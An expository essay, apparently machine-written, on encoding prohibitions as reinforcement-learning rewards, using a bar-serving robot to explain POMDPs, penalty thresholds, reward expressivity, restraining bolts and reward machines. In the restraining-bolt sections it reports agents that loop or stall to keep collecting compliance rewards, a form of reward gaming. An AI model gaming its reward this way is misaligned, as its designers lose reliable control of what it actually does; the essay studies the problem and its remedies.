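# Whether rewards can encode prohibitions when the agent cannot perceive the facts they depend on

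## The rule, the agent and the terms needed to discuss them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. The designer decides what earns it, and this is the main way to tell the agent what it should do. Goals are easy to express as rewards. A chess program gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a program learning to escape from a maze gets −1 for every step it spends inside, so it learns to leave quickly. It is less obvious how to express a prohibition such as "never serve alcohol to minors". The rule sets no target to reach, and whether it applies depends on the customer's age, which a machine may be unable to perceive.

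Take a robot that serves drinks in a bar and has that one rule to keep.

### The parts of the rule

*The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright's *Norm and Action*, divides prescriptions into six components: the rule's character (whether something ought to, may or must not happen), its content, its condition of application, the authority that issues it, the subject it addresses and the occasions it covers. The rule in the bar is a prohibition because its character is "must not". Its content is serving alcohol, and its authority is the legislature. Its subject, for design purposes, is the robot, though a court would probably look to the robot's owner.

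Von Wright calls a norm categorical if it applies whenever there is an opportunity to do the act it governs, and hypothetical if some further condition must also hold. "Never serve alcohol" is categorical because it applies whenever there is a drink to hand over and somebody to take it. A robot could follow this rule if it knew what was in the bottles. Adding "to minors" makes the rule hypothetical and causes nearly all the difficulty, because the robot must then also know whether the customer is a minor.

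*Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015), a paper on programs that check the conduct of other agents, writes a norm more compactly, as a triple of character, condition and action. The bar's rule becomes ⟨prohibition, the customer is under age, serve alcohol⟩. Serving alcohol while the customer is under age then violates the norm, whether or not anybody notices.

Each part of the rule makes its own demand on the robot's senses or memory.

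The robot knows which movements it has made, but whether a movement counts as serving alcohol also depends on what is in the glass and who takes it. The rule as worded prohibits serving alcohol, not drinking it, so it does not cover a case where an adult buys a beer and later passes it to a fifteen-year-old.

Age is harder to perceive because it depends on a date of birth and today's date, and neither is visible in a face. Even a robot with flawless eyesight could infer it only from signs such as a mature appearance, an identity card or a wristband from the door staff.

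The robot also has to match the age to the right person. Suppose a woman shows her card at nine and a woman orders at eleven. The earlier check helps only if the robot remembers it and can tell that this is the same woman.

"Never" means that the rule applies on what von Wright would call an unlimited number of occasions. On any single occasion, the word adds nothing to what the robot must know. If the robot refuses each minor who asks for a drink, it keeps the rule for the whole night without having to remember earlier servings. A limit of two drinks per customer would be different, because the robot would have to count. The word makes the job much harder for anyone checking the robot afterwards, because one bad serving among ten thousand is enough to break the rule.

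### One customer as a learning problem

A customer walks up and orders a beer. The *state* is the full description of the situation at that moment, including what the customer ordered, what is in the glass and how old the customer is, whether or not the robot can see these facts. The robot's possible *actions* are to serve, refuse or ask for a card. An *observation* is what its sensors deliver at one moment, such as a camera image of a youngish face. The *history* is the sequence of observations and actions so far, such as seeing a youngish face, asking for a card and seeing a date of birth twenty-five years ago on it.

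A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on the information it has. If the robot can see the state, the policy can map states directly to actions; otherwise it has to use observations, either the latest one or the whole history. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy as a function that takes the history and the newest observation and returns a probability for each action.

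The *reward function* assigns a number to what happens at each step. One possible function for the bar gives +1 for serving an adult, −10 for serving a minor and 0 for anything else. These numbers are arbitrary. This function is a *Markov reward* because it depends only on the current state and action. A reward that also depended on earlier events, such as the customer's previous two drinks, would be Markov only if the state recorded them.

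Training pushes the agent towards the policy with the highest *expected total reward*, meaning the sum of rewards over time, averaged over everything that chance decides. Later rewards usually count for less. A *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay, so that the total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give a second reading of the same sum: it is what the agent would expect to collect if rewards kept their full value but the run had a chance of 1 − γ of ending at each step. With γ at 0.9, it is as if the bar might close for good after any action, with a chance of one in ten.

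Suppose that nine customers in ten are adults, that each orders one drink, that all of them carry genuine cards, and that γ is 0.9. Four policies then have these expected totals for one customer:

| Policy | What the robot must have available | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Serve everyone | Nothing | −0.1 |
| Refuse everyone | Nothing | 0 |
| Ask for a card, then serve adults only | The history | 0.81 |
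| Serve adults at once, refuse minors | The customer's age | 0.9 |

Serving everyone earns 0.9 × 1 from the adults and loses 0.1 × 10 on the minors. Asking for a card avoids that loss but delays the sale by one step, which multiplies the 0.9 by the discount factor. The gap of 0.09 between the last two rows is the reward the robot loses because it cannot see ages directly. The gap would be wider if some customers had forged cards or had left theirs at home.

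Discounting is a slightly awkward fit for a prohibition, because the law does not treat a violation at midnight as milder than one at eight. The mismatch is limited, though, because discounting shrinks only penalties that come later than the choice that led to them. When midnight comes, the robot weighs the penalty for serving the minor in front of it at full value. But if the robot unlocks a self-service tap, a minor draws a beer from it forty steps later, and the reward function treats that as serving, the penalty of 10 counts for only about 0.15 when the robot decides to unlock the tap.

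### When the agent sees the state and when it does not

The standard model of such a problem is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). The name refers to the Markov property, which means that, given the current state and action, nothing earlier changes the probability of what comes next or the expected reward. This is mainly a requirement on whoever describes the problem, who has to include in the state everything about the past that still makes a difference. For example, if it matters whether this customer has already shown a card, the state must include that fact.

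An MDP allows for chance events, such as the robot spilling the drink or the customer walking off. It does not allow the agent to be uncertain about the current state, because the agent has, in the words of Kaelbling and colleagues, "complete and perfect perceptual abilities". The bar would be an MDP if, for example, door staff registered every guest's date of birth and the robot could match each guest to the register without error.

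A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, drops that assumption. It keeps the four ingredients and adds a set of possible observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability that the agent receives observation o after taking action a and landing in state s′. In the bar, O would give how often a minor looks like an adult to the camera and how often a request for a card produces a forged one. *Partial observability* means that the observations do not determine the state.

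Kaelbling and colleagues use the example of a robot finding its way around an office building where many corridors look alike. If it acts on its latest observation alone, it does the same thing in every place that looks the same. Adding some randomness helps a little, since the robot will sometimes take the right turn. The drink-serving robot has the same problem with faces, because a policy that uses only the current image must treat customers who look alike the same way. Randomness is a much poorer remedy here because a robot that decides at random whether to serve customers whose age is in doubt will serve some minors, which is worse than losing time to a wrong turn.

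Memory helps in both settings, as do actions that gather information. The POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, and most actions do some of both. Asking for an ID card delays the queue and reveals a date of birth, and a single calculation of expected reward includes both effects.

In a POMDP, the reward function depends on the true state, even though the agent may not be able to observe that state fully. The definition therefore allows a designer to write R(minor, serve) = −10 for a robot that cannot tell a minor from an adult.

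### Where the debate arose

The argument over what rewards can express goes back to the *reward hypothesis* of Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. Bowling and colleagues, who date the hypothesis to 2004, pair it with the computer scientist John McCarthy's view that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build artificial intelligence, and a prohibition that no reward could express would be a gap in that approach.

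Opinion has since become more guarded. Bowling and colleagues set out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without calling it true or false. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list it as one of the dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. In machine ethics, the field that tries to give machines moral rules to act on, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) objected in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that norms that depend on the past do not fit a reward based on the present state. In the same year, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) used the example of a robot much like this one tending bar at a concert venue in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. More recently, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) looks for ways to curb what it calls norm avoidance, assuming that the agent does not know in advance whether an action will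 break a norm.

### Three separate questions

Disagreements about rewards and rules often run together matters that have different answers. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, made a useful cut. They imagine a designer, Alice, who first settles what she wants done and then looks for a reward that will get a learning agent, Bob, to do it. What the task is and whether a reward can express it are separate issues, and they note that Alice's knowledge of the task may far exceed what Bob can perceive. In the bar the task is already clear, since the law states it. Three questions remain:

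1. Can a designer write the rule as a reward function?
2. Can the agent follow the rule with what it perceives and remembers?
3. Can anyone tell afterwards whether it did?

A *specification* is any formal statement of what an agent should do, such as a reward function, a constraint or a logical formula. The −10 for serving a minor is a specification that takes one line to write, but somebody still has to apply it. Bowling and colleagues distinguish between rewards that the agent can compute from its own observations and rewards that an outside observer supplies. During training in a simulator, the outside observer is the programmer, who knows every simulated customer's age because they assigned it. A real bar may have no such observer, and then nobody can apply the −10 correctly, however well the designer chose it.

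Ethicists commonly hold that "ought" implies "can", so a rule binds only those who are able to keep it. A robot that cannot perceive age is still bound by the rule, because it can always refuse everyone. That would soon put the bar out of business, so the question is whether the robot can keep the rule and still serve adults. Following the rule is a matter of policy, which makes it different from merely not breaking the rule. A robot that serves everyone on a night when no minor comes in has not broken the rule, but it is not following it either, because it would have served a minor who came in.

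Checking compliance depends on what the checker can see, which may be more or less than the robot sees. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* considers a monitor that sees only some of the agents' actions. It can establish from a single observed violation that an agent broke a prohibition, but it cannot establish that the agent complied, because it may have missed a violation. For obligations, it can confirm that an agent did what was required, but not that the agent failed to do it. A camera over half the counter would have these limits, and even a camera over the whole counter would not reveal anyone's age. To avoid false accusations, the paper's monitor applies a norm only when it is certain that the norm's condition holds. If it had a complete film of every drink served but no information about anyone's age, it would report no violations, however many had occurred.

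## Encoding the rule when the agent sees every relevant fact

Suppose the robot can see each customer's age, as in the bar with the guest register. A designer can then encode the rule with a reward of −1 for serving alcohol to a minor and 0 for everything else.

No reward is positive, so no policy can have an expected total above 0. A policy that never serves a minor gets exactly 0, which makes it optimal. A policy with any chance of serving a minor gets less than 0, because even a small chance of a heavily discounted penalty lowers the expected total. The optimal policies are therefore exactly the ones that never break the rule.

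These rewards do not distinguish a robot that follows the rule from one that never gets the chance to break it. If the robot also works the door and turns every minor away, its total is 0 even if it would serve a minor who got in. Abel and colleagues give a two-state example in which no reward can distinguish two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. The remedy is to start some training runs with a minor already at the counter, so that every situation has some chance of arising.

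### How large the penalty must be

With these rewards alone, the robot gets as much reward by refusing everyone as by running the bar well, so the designer will want to add rewards for sales. The penalty for serving a minor must then outweigh anything the robot could gain from it.

Suppose a minor orders a beer and the robot can always refuse. Let the other rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and let γ be the discount factor.

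- If the robot serves, it pays the penalty P at once. Its other rewards from this step on add up to at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so its total is at most 1/(1 − γ) − P.
- If it refuses this minor and every later one, it pays no penalty and collects at least 0.

Any P above 1/(1 − γ) therefore makes serving the worse choice. The threshold is 10 for a discount factor of 0.9, 100 for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999. The reward function used earlier has a discount factor of 0.9 and a penalty of exactly 10, which is still enough because that function gives no reward for a sale to a minor. Any gains from serving therefore start at the next step and total at most 9.

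This figure covers the worst case, such as a bar where the owner's teenage son will switch the robot off for good unless he gets a beer. In an ordinary bar, refusing a minor loses one sale and doesn't affect whether the next customer comes, so any penalty above 1 would be enough.

The calculation assumes that the penalty arrives at the same step as the choice, which is not true of the self-service tap in the earlier example. Even if a minor is certain to use the tap forty steps after the robot unlocks it, the penalty would have to be about 680 instead of 10 to guarantee that the robot leaves it locked. The calculation also assumes that the robot knows it is serving a minor. A violation that is only probable requires a different calculation.

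### What it means for a reward to express a task

The prohibition was easy to encode, but some tasks that look just as simple are impossible. To show this, Abel and colleagues first had to define what it means for a reward to express a task. They consider three kinds of task:

- *A set of acceptable policies.* The reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies are optimal and all others are worse. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may differ in their totals as long as each beats every unacceptable one.
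- *An ordering of policies.* The designer ranks some policies above others and may declare some of them equal. The expected totals must come out in that order.
- *An ordering of trajectories.* A trajectory is one particular sequence of states and actions, such as everything that happened on Friday night. The discounted rewards along each sequence must add up to totals in the designer's order.

For each kind, they prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. Their main example has two states and two actions, and the agent should take each action in exactly one of the states. In the bar, this could mean that Ann and Ben, both adults, come to the counter in turn and the robot should serve exactly one of them.

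Let a₁ be the robot's discounted reward for serving Ann and a₀ its discounted reward for refusing her, and let b₁ and b₀ be the corresponding rewards for Ben. The two acceptable policies earn a₁ + b₀ and a₀ + b₁. The two unacceptable ones, serving both and serving neither, earn a₁ + b₁ and a₀ + b₀. Both pairs have the same total, a₁ + a₀ + b₁ + b₀, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

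The rule about minors avoids this problem because it applies to one state at a time. Whether the robot may serve one customer does not depend on what it does with any other, so the designer can list the forbidden combinations of state and action and attach a penalty to each. Other prohibitions compare actions across states. "Do not treat Ann and Ben differently" swaps the acceptable and unacceptable policies in the example, and by the same sum, no reward can encode it. Bans on discrimination often have this form.

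Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, reach a similar limit by starting from preferences. They add one axiom, memorylessness, to the standard axioms of expected utility. It requires that the preference between two futures not depend on what has already happened. These axioms give each step a reward and a factor that multiplies all later rewards. A plain sum of rewards requires a stronger axiom. A rule to serve exactly one of two customers, Ann and Ben, violates even memorylessness, because refusing Ben is better than serving him only if the robot has already served Ann.

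A Markov reward also cannot express the reading of "never" on which serving two minors in a night is exactly as bad as serving one, unless the state records that a violation has already happened. Suppose two minors come in turn, and the rewards for serving them are x and y. If serving both is exactly as bad as serving either one, then x + y = x and x + y = y, so x and y are both 0 and serving minors carries no penalty. Without that record in the state, a Markov reward can still forbid violations, but each additional violation must add to the penalty.

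To measure how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient method, based on linear programming, that constructs a suitable reward or determines that none exists. The designer generally has to know the environment, because a task may be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both. The penalty for serving minors is an exception, because its threshold depends only on the range of the other rewards, the discount factor and the option to refuse, so the same penalty can be used in different bars.

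Despite these negative results, a simple reward can make any fixed policy optimal if the policy picks one action in each state. The reward is 1 when the robot takes that action and 0 otherwise. But the designer must already know the right action in every state, and could then have programmed the robot directly. The reward also favors one way of doing the task over others that are just as good. If it is 1 for serving Ann and refusing Ben, the opposite choice earns 0, although it was equally acceptable. A prohibition should rule out only the forbidden act, so that training can find the best way to run the bar.

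### Paying the robot while the rule is true

A designer could instead write the rule as the logical sentence "At every moment, if the customer is a minor, the robot does not serve alcohol" and reward the robot as long as it is true, rather than penalising the forbidden act. But logic counts an "if … then" sentence as true whenever the "if" part is false, which logicians call *vacuous* truth. The sentence is therefore true not only when the robot refuses a minor, but also when it serves adults or the bar is empty.

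Lawyers would say that the rule does not apply in an empty bar. *Reward Machines and Norms* (Alechina and Logan, 2025) defines conditional obligations in the same way. An obligation is triggered when its condition holds, and only after that can an agent satisfy or violate it. The logical sentence is true both when the obligation is satisfied and when it is not triggered, so a reward based on that sentence is given in both cases.

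This can do harm only if the robot can affect how long the run lasts. Giving the robot a reward of r for every step without a violation is equivalent to giving it r at every step and subtracting r at each step with a violation. If the bar closes at midnight whatever happens, the r given at every step adds up to the same total under every policy, so the scheme works exactly like a penalty of r. But if the run ends when the robot has served the last customer, the robot can get more reward by keeping that customer waiting.

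### Restraining bolts

The best-known scheme for adding logical rules to a learning agent is the *restraining bolt*, named after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a separate component with its own sensors and rules, which adds its own rewards to those the agent already receives. The designer writes each rule in a temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Software then turns the formula into a finite automaton, a simple machine that updates its state from the facts at each step to track how far the rule is satisfied. The bolt gives its reward when the automaton is in an accepting state. It also passes the automaton's current state to the agent as an extra input, because the agent may need to act differently at different stages.

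In one of their examples, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It must serve each person exactly one drink and one snack, and it must not serve alcohol to minors. The robot can perceive where people and items are, but only the bolt has access to each person's identity, age and what they have already received.

De Giacomo and colleagues present a proof that the agent can still learn an optimal policy from its own inputs and the automaton's state. One step of the proof drops the bolt's facts from the probabilities of what happens next. This is valid only if the agent's inputs and the automaton's state already contain everything in those facts that helps predict what happens next. A robot that sees ages meets this condition, but one that cannot tell a minor from an adult does not, because the chance that serving someone breaks the rule depends on their age.

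They tested bolts in simulation on three tasks. In the video game Breakout, the agent had to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. In Sapientino, a children's game, a robot had to visit coloured cells in a set order. The third task was the party. The agent learned to satisfy the rules in all three, with training times ranging from three minutes to an hour. These rules mostly describe something to finish, and a training run stopped as soon as the agent satisfied the formula, so the agent could not gain by waiting.

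In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan found that agents rewarded for complying with conditional rules got stuck in cycles to keep collecting the reward. They also worked through a small example in which no size of reward works. A merchant earns 50 points for collecting a resource and 100 for delivering it to the market. A rule forbids taking wood from trees, and the restraining bolt gives a reward of r for every step at which the merchant is not breaking the rule. The discount factor is 0.9.

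Taking the wood earns the merchant 50 points at once and another 100 six steps later, but forfeits one reward of r. Obeying is better only if r is above 103.1. However, the merchant can also stay in an area full of bandits, fail to escape fifteen times, and collect r each time before losing 50 points at the end. Finishing the journey is better than this only if r is below 60.0, so no value of r meets both conditions.

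The clash depends partly on the assumption that the merchant loses only one payment for a violation. Read literally, an "always" rule stays false for the rest of the run once the merchant has broken it. If the merchant lost all the remaining payments, any r between about 22 and 60 would work. But if the merchant can wait forever, the upper limit falls to 21.6, just below the lower limit, and no r works.

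Neufeld and colleagues' remedy is a *normative restraining bolt*, which describes the violation, "at some point the customer is a minor and the robot serves alcohol", and gives a negative reward when it happens. When the rule does not apply, the bolt gives no reward or penalty. The idea goes back to the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as something whose breach necessarily brings a sanction. For the rule about minors, the bolt produces the penalty from the start of this discussion, now derived from a formula. The new version lets formulas mention the agent's actions as well as the state, which a rule about serving needs.

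The formula for violating a "never" rule is true if the forbidden event happens at some point, so it stays true forever after the first violation and the automaton cannot register a second one. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation. Without the reset, an agent that had entered one forbidden area had no reason to stay out of the next.

### Exceptions and duties after a violation

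Real rules have exceptions. Suppose the law allowed a minor to have a glass of wine with a meal if a parent was present. In a normative restraining bolt, the designer keeps the penalty for serving a minor and adds a reward of equal size for serving one under those conditions, so that the two cancel. Neufeld and colleagues tried this with the merchant, setting a penalty of 100 for taking wood and a reward of 100 for taking it while carrying none, and the merchant took wood exactly once.

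An earlier approach used a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from facts and rules, to answer such questions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a driver who must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. To apply these rules, the prover needs a definition of "safe" and a statement that turning right counts as proceeding. During training, the prover checks each action, and the agent is punished if the action is forbidden. The paper reports that this works with a punishment of any size. This is consistent with the threshold calculated above, because the method treats compliance as a separate objective and weighs it against the agent's other goal in a later step. The method is slow because the prover has to run at every training step.

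Other duties arise only once somebody has broken a rule. If the robot has served a minor, it should at least take the glass back. Philosophers call these *contrary-to-duty obligations*. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), by two of the researchers who developed normative restraining bolts, gives an example from driving. A car should keep ten metres from the vehicles in front and behind. If the vehicle behind comes closer, the car should slow down to leave more room in front.

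A single formula that joins both duties works badly here, because serving the minor makes the whole formula false and taking the glass back cannot make it true again. With separate penalties, the robot loses, say, 100 for serving the minor and another 20 if it doesn't take the glass back. The second amount should be a penalty for failing to act, because a reward for taking the glass back would offset part of the penalty for serving the minor.

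In the merchant's world, Neufeld and colleagues set a penalty of 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over the goods when attacked there. The merchant could not avoid the first dangerous area. It went through, handed over its goods, and then avoided the second area even though the route through it offered more resources.

### Computing the penalties from a ranking

The researchers had found these penalties by trial and error. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025), the paper that the Robohub article summarises, uses an algorithm instead. The designer only ranks the rules by importance. The algorithm treats each rule as a separate objective and works out which policies are best for some choice of penalties. From these it picks the policy with the fewest violations of the top rule, breaking ties by the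 fewest violations of the second, and so on, with the agent's own goal last. Finally, it calculates the smallest penalties that make this policy optimal. The paper calls the result an *ordered normative restraining bolt*.

The accompanying theorems concern the expected number of violations, with later ones discounted. If the rules never conflict, some policy minimizes this number for every rule at once. If they do conflict, some policy still fits the ranking, and an optimal learner trained with the calculated penalties will find it.

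In one experiment, the merchant's most important rule was to reach the market before sunset, and its second was to avoid dangerous areas. The only route to the market passed through a dangerous area. With just the second rule, the merchant circled near home until time ran out. With both, it crossed the first dangerous area and avoided the next. The penalties came out at 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the more important rule got the smaller penalty. A penalty has to match what the agent would gain by breaking the rule, and that gain may have little to do with how important the rule is.

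For the two rules about bandits, the algorithm arrived at 2.9 and 67.7, a little over half of the researchers' hand-set values of 5 and 120. The agent also learns a separate estimate for each rule, so the designer can suspend a rule without retraining.

The algorithm requires a lot of computation. For the two rules in the sunset experiment, on a small grid, the calculation took about two and a half hours and needed a machine with up to 256 GB of memory. In the worst case, the number of policies to compare grows exponentially with the number of states. For a single prohibition that the agent can always obey, the simple threshold of 1/(1 − γ) is enough. The algorithm is worth using when rules conflict and an excessive penalty for breaking one would outweigh the penalty for breaking another.

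In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) give up exact calculation to handle larger problems. They train neural networks to play Pac-Man under various rules and search for good penalties by trying a hundred combinations per set of rules. They also relax the strict ranking, because a strict ranking can paralyse an agent when some risk of violation is unavoidable.

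The simplest rule forbids Pac-Man to eat ghosts, which are worth 200 points each. Without a penalty, one type of agent ate 3.7 ghosts per game. A penalty of about 1,640 reduced this to 0.009, or roughly one violation in 110 games, and the average score dropped from 1,490 to 869. The threshold calculated earlier guarantees compliance only for an optimal policy. Training produces an approximation of that policy, so violations can still occur.

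The more complicated rules worked too, though not as well. When an exception allowed Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost, the same type of agent ate 1.9 blue ghosts and broke the rule 0.05 times per game. In another test, Pac-Man had to stop for a turn after eating a ghost. An agent trained with a different algorithm ate about 1.1 ghosts per game and almost never skipped the stop.

All these results assume that the bolt receives reliable information about which facts hold. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a faulty detector would cause some innocent acts to be punished and some violations to go unpunished. Their experiments suggest that the agent's own perception matters too. When it had to play from screen images instead of a prepared list of facts, violations of the rule with the blue-ghost exception roughly doubled to 0.10 per game. Ghosts turn pale when they are edible,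 and the agent had difficulty telling the blue ghost from the orange one.

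## Rules that depend on the past and on who the customer is

To apply the rule about minors, the robot needs to know only about the customer in front of it. Other rules, such as "do not serve anyone whose ID was refused earlier tonight" and "no more than three drinks per person", also depend on earlier events. Suppose a man orders a beer at eleven and shows an ID that looks valid. Whether the robot may serve him depends on what happened at nine, and nothing at the counter shows that. Even if the robot's *detectors*, the components that report whether a fact named in a rule holds, never make a mistake, the robot has to remember the relevant events and match them to the right person.

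### Two rooms and a corridor

Arnold and colleagues supported their objection to rewards with an example that has only three states. They label the states with letters, but one can picture a robot that moves between a left room and a right room through a corridor. From either room, its only move is into the corridor. From the corridor, it can go left or right. It has two norms to obey:

- If it is in the left room, it must be in the corridor one step later and in the right room one step after that.
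- If it is in the right room, it must be in the corridor one step later and must not be in the right room one step after that.

If the robot starts in the left room, the first norm takes it through the corridor to the right room. The second takes it back to the corridor and bars the right room, so it ends up in the left room, where the first norm applies again. On successive visits to the corridor, it must therefore go right, then left, then right, and so on.

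No Markov reward can make this alternation the uniquely best behaviour. Let L be the most reward the robot can expect to collect from the corridor onwards if it goes left now, and R the most if it goes right. Both numbers depend on the rewards and on where the robot can get to from here, but not on the room it came from. If L is larger, going left is best on every visit, and if R is larger, going right is. If they are equal, alternating is optimal, but so is always going right. The same reasoning works in any MDP with a finite number of states and actions, so a Markov reward in such an MDP always has an optimal policy that is *memoryless*, meaning that it depends only on the current state.

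Every memoryless policy breaks these norms repeatedly. A robot that always goes right makes the correct choice once and then shuttles between the corridor and the right room, breaking the second norm each time. A robot that always goes left never leaves the left side and breaks the first norm each time. If the robot instead chooses at random, going right with probability b, it arrives from the right room a share b of the time and then wrongly goes right again with probability b. The same reasoning applies to the left, so the share of wrong choices is b² + (1 − b)². This share is lowest, at one half, when b = 1/2.

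Arnold and colleagues give the failure rate as 50 per cent for both fixed and random policies, but the two rates are shares of different totals. A fixed policy fails on half of all steps, because the robot has a choice only at every other step and gets practically all of its choices wrong. A robot that chooses by flipping a fair coin gets half of its choices wrong.

One bit of memory is enough to fix this. If the state also records which room the robot was in last, the corridor becomes two states, "corridor, coming from the left" and "corridor, coming from the right". A reward of −1 for turning back in either state, and 0 for everything else, makes the required alternation optimal and every policy that breaks the norms worse.

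### Explicit norms or a larger state

Arnold and colleagues called this repair "moral splitting", because it separates states that differ only in morally relevant history. They were arguing specifically against *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program watches people act and infers a reward function that would explain their behaviour. Such a program takes the list of states as given, so someone else has to split them. They concluded that a machine should represent its norms explicitly, as logical statements.

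Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz tested the point on a simulated care robot in a follow-up paper, *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (2018). A patient occasionally signals that they want care or no longer want it, and the robot must act on the latest signal. The state contains any signal given at that moment and whether the robot gave care at the previous step, but not what the patient currently wants. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to train the robot on 30 demonstrations of correct behaviour, each 30 steps long, and repeated the experiment 500 times. The trained robot did the wrong thing in 30 to 70 per cent of steps. Because the two signals were equally likely, a robot that ignored them would have been wrong about half the time.

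The experiment is weaker evidence than the corridor, because this task does have a memoryless solution. The robot obeys the signal when there is one and otherwise repeats its previous action, which the state records. If it starts correctly, it will continue to act correctly, and a reward of 1 for each of these choices makes that policy optimal. So the learning program failed to find a suitable reward, although one existed. The robot's previous action served as the missing bit of memory. A drinks robot could create a similar record by stamping the hand of anyone whose card it refuses.

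Kasenberg and colleagues accept that adding the missing fact to the state works for any one norm, but object that nobody knows in advance which facts a robot will need for norms it has yet to learn. Choosing the right facts would almost amount to knowing the norm already. Recording everything doesn't work either, because a robot whose state contains its whole past is never in the same state twice and cannot learn from repetition. The remaining option is to enlarge the state to suit each new norm, and they point out that their own method, which infers logical formulas from behaviour, does this.

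Their objection is much stronger for a robot that is supposed to learn a bar's customs by watching the staff than for a designer who has the house rules in writing, because the written rules tell the designer what to record. In the designer's case, the two camps describe the same procedure, which is to write the norm down, work out what it requires the robot to remember, and add that to the state.

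Another argument for explicit norms, made by Scheutz and Little in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, is that agents trained on rewards never form general principles, so they cannot reason with them, trade them off or cite them when asked for a reason. This is true of a robot if nobody kept the formula that produced its rewards. But if the written rule and its record stay in the system, the robot can report that it refused the man's card at ten past nine and that the house rule bars him for the night.

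### Writing rules about time

The usual language for writing such rules down is *linear temporal logic*, or LTL. It takes statements that are true or false at a single moment, such as "the robot serves this customer", and adds operators that refer to other moments. In the notation of Kasenberg and colleagues:

- G φ means that φ is true now and at every later step ("always").
- F φ means that φ is true now or at some later step ("eventually").
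- X φ means that φ is true at the next step.
- φ U ψ means that ψ will be true at some point and φ stays true until then.

The first corridor norm becomes G(left → X(corridor ∧ X right)), where → stands for "if … then" and ∧ for "and". For a single customer, the rule about refused cards is

G(refused → G ¬served)

where ¬ means "not". In words: at every moment, if the robot refuses this customer's ID, then from that moment on it does not serve them. The drinks limit is longer, because the formula has to spell out the four servings that must not happen:

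¬F(served ∧ X F(served ∧ X F(served ∧ X F served)))

Standard LTL describes sequences that never end. The first rule refers to "tonight", and a night at the bar is finite, so LTLf, the version for finite sequences, fits better. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) describes LTLf as the basis of most current work on writing rewards in logic.

### A machine for the refused ID

A formula states the rule but does not record what has happened. Designers use a *reward machine* for this, a finite automaton that takes detected events as input, keeps track of the relevant past and gives rewards accordingly. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) is the main account. The restraining bolts described earlier work in much the same way, using an automaton built from a formula.

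*Counting Reward Automata* (2023) formally defines the machine with five parts: a finite set of machine states, a starting state, a set of terminal states, a transition function that determines the next machine state from the current one and the detected events, and a function that assigns an ordinary reward function to each machine state. So the machine switches between reward functions as the night goes on.

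Two machine states are enough for the refused-ID rule with one customer, plus a terminal state that the machine enters at closing time. The machine starts in "clear".

| Machine state | Detected event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Robot serves the customer | Clear | 0 |
| Clear | Robot refuses the customer's ID | Refused | 0 |
| Refused | Robot refuses the ID again | Refused | 0 |
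| Refused | Robot serves the customer | Refused | −P |

Any other event leaves the machine's state unchanged and gives a reward of 0. Suppose the robot serves a man at eight, refuses his card at nine, when card checks begin, and serves him again at eleven. The machine gives rewards of 0, 0 and −P. The robot did the same thing at eight and at eleven, but the rewards differ because the machine's state had changed.

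To train the robot, the designer pairs each state of the bar with each state of the machine, which here doubles the number of states. The reward is Markov again over these pairs. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes this as the role of a reward machine, which holds just enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward into a Markov one. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, prove for a similar device that a memoryless policy on the pairs can pursue the original goal optimally. *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2023) notes, for discounted rewards, that the same policy is a finite-memory policy on the bar's states alone.

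As with restraining bolts, the robot has to receive the machine's state as an input. Otherwise, the reward for serving the same man would seem to the robot to change at random. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) points out this flaw in an earlier system.

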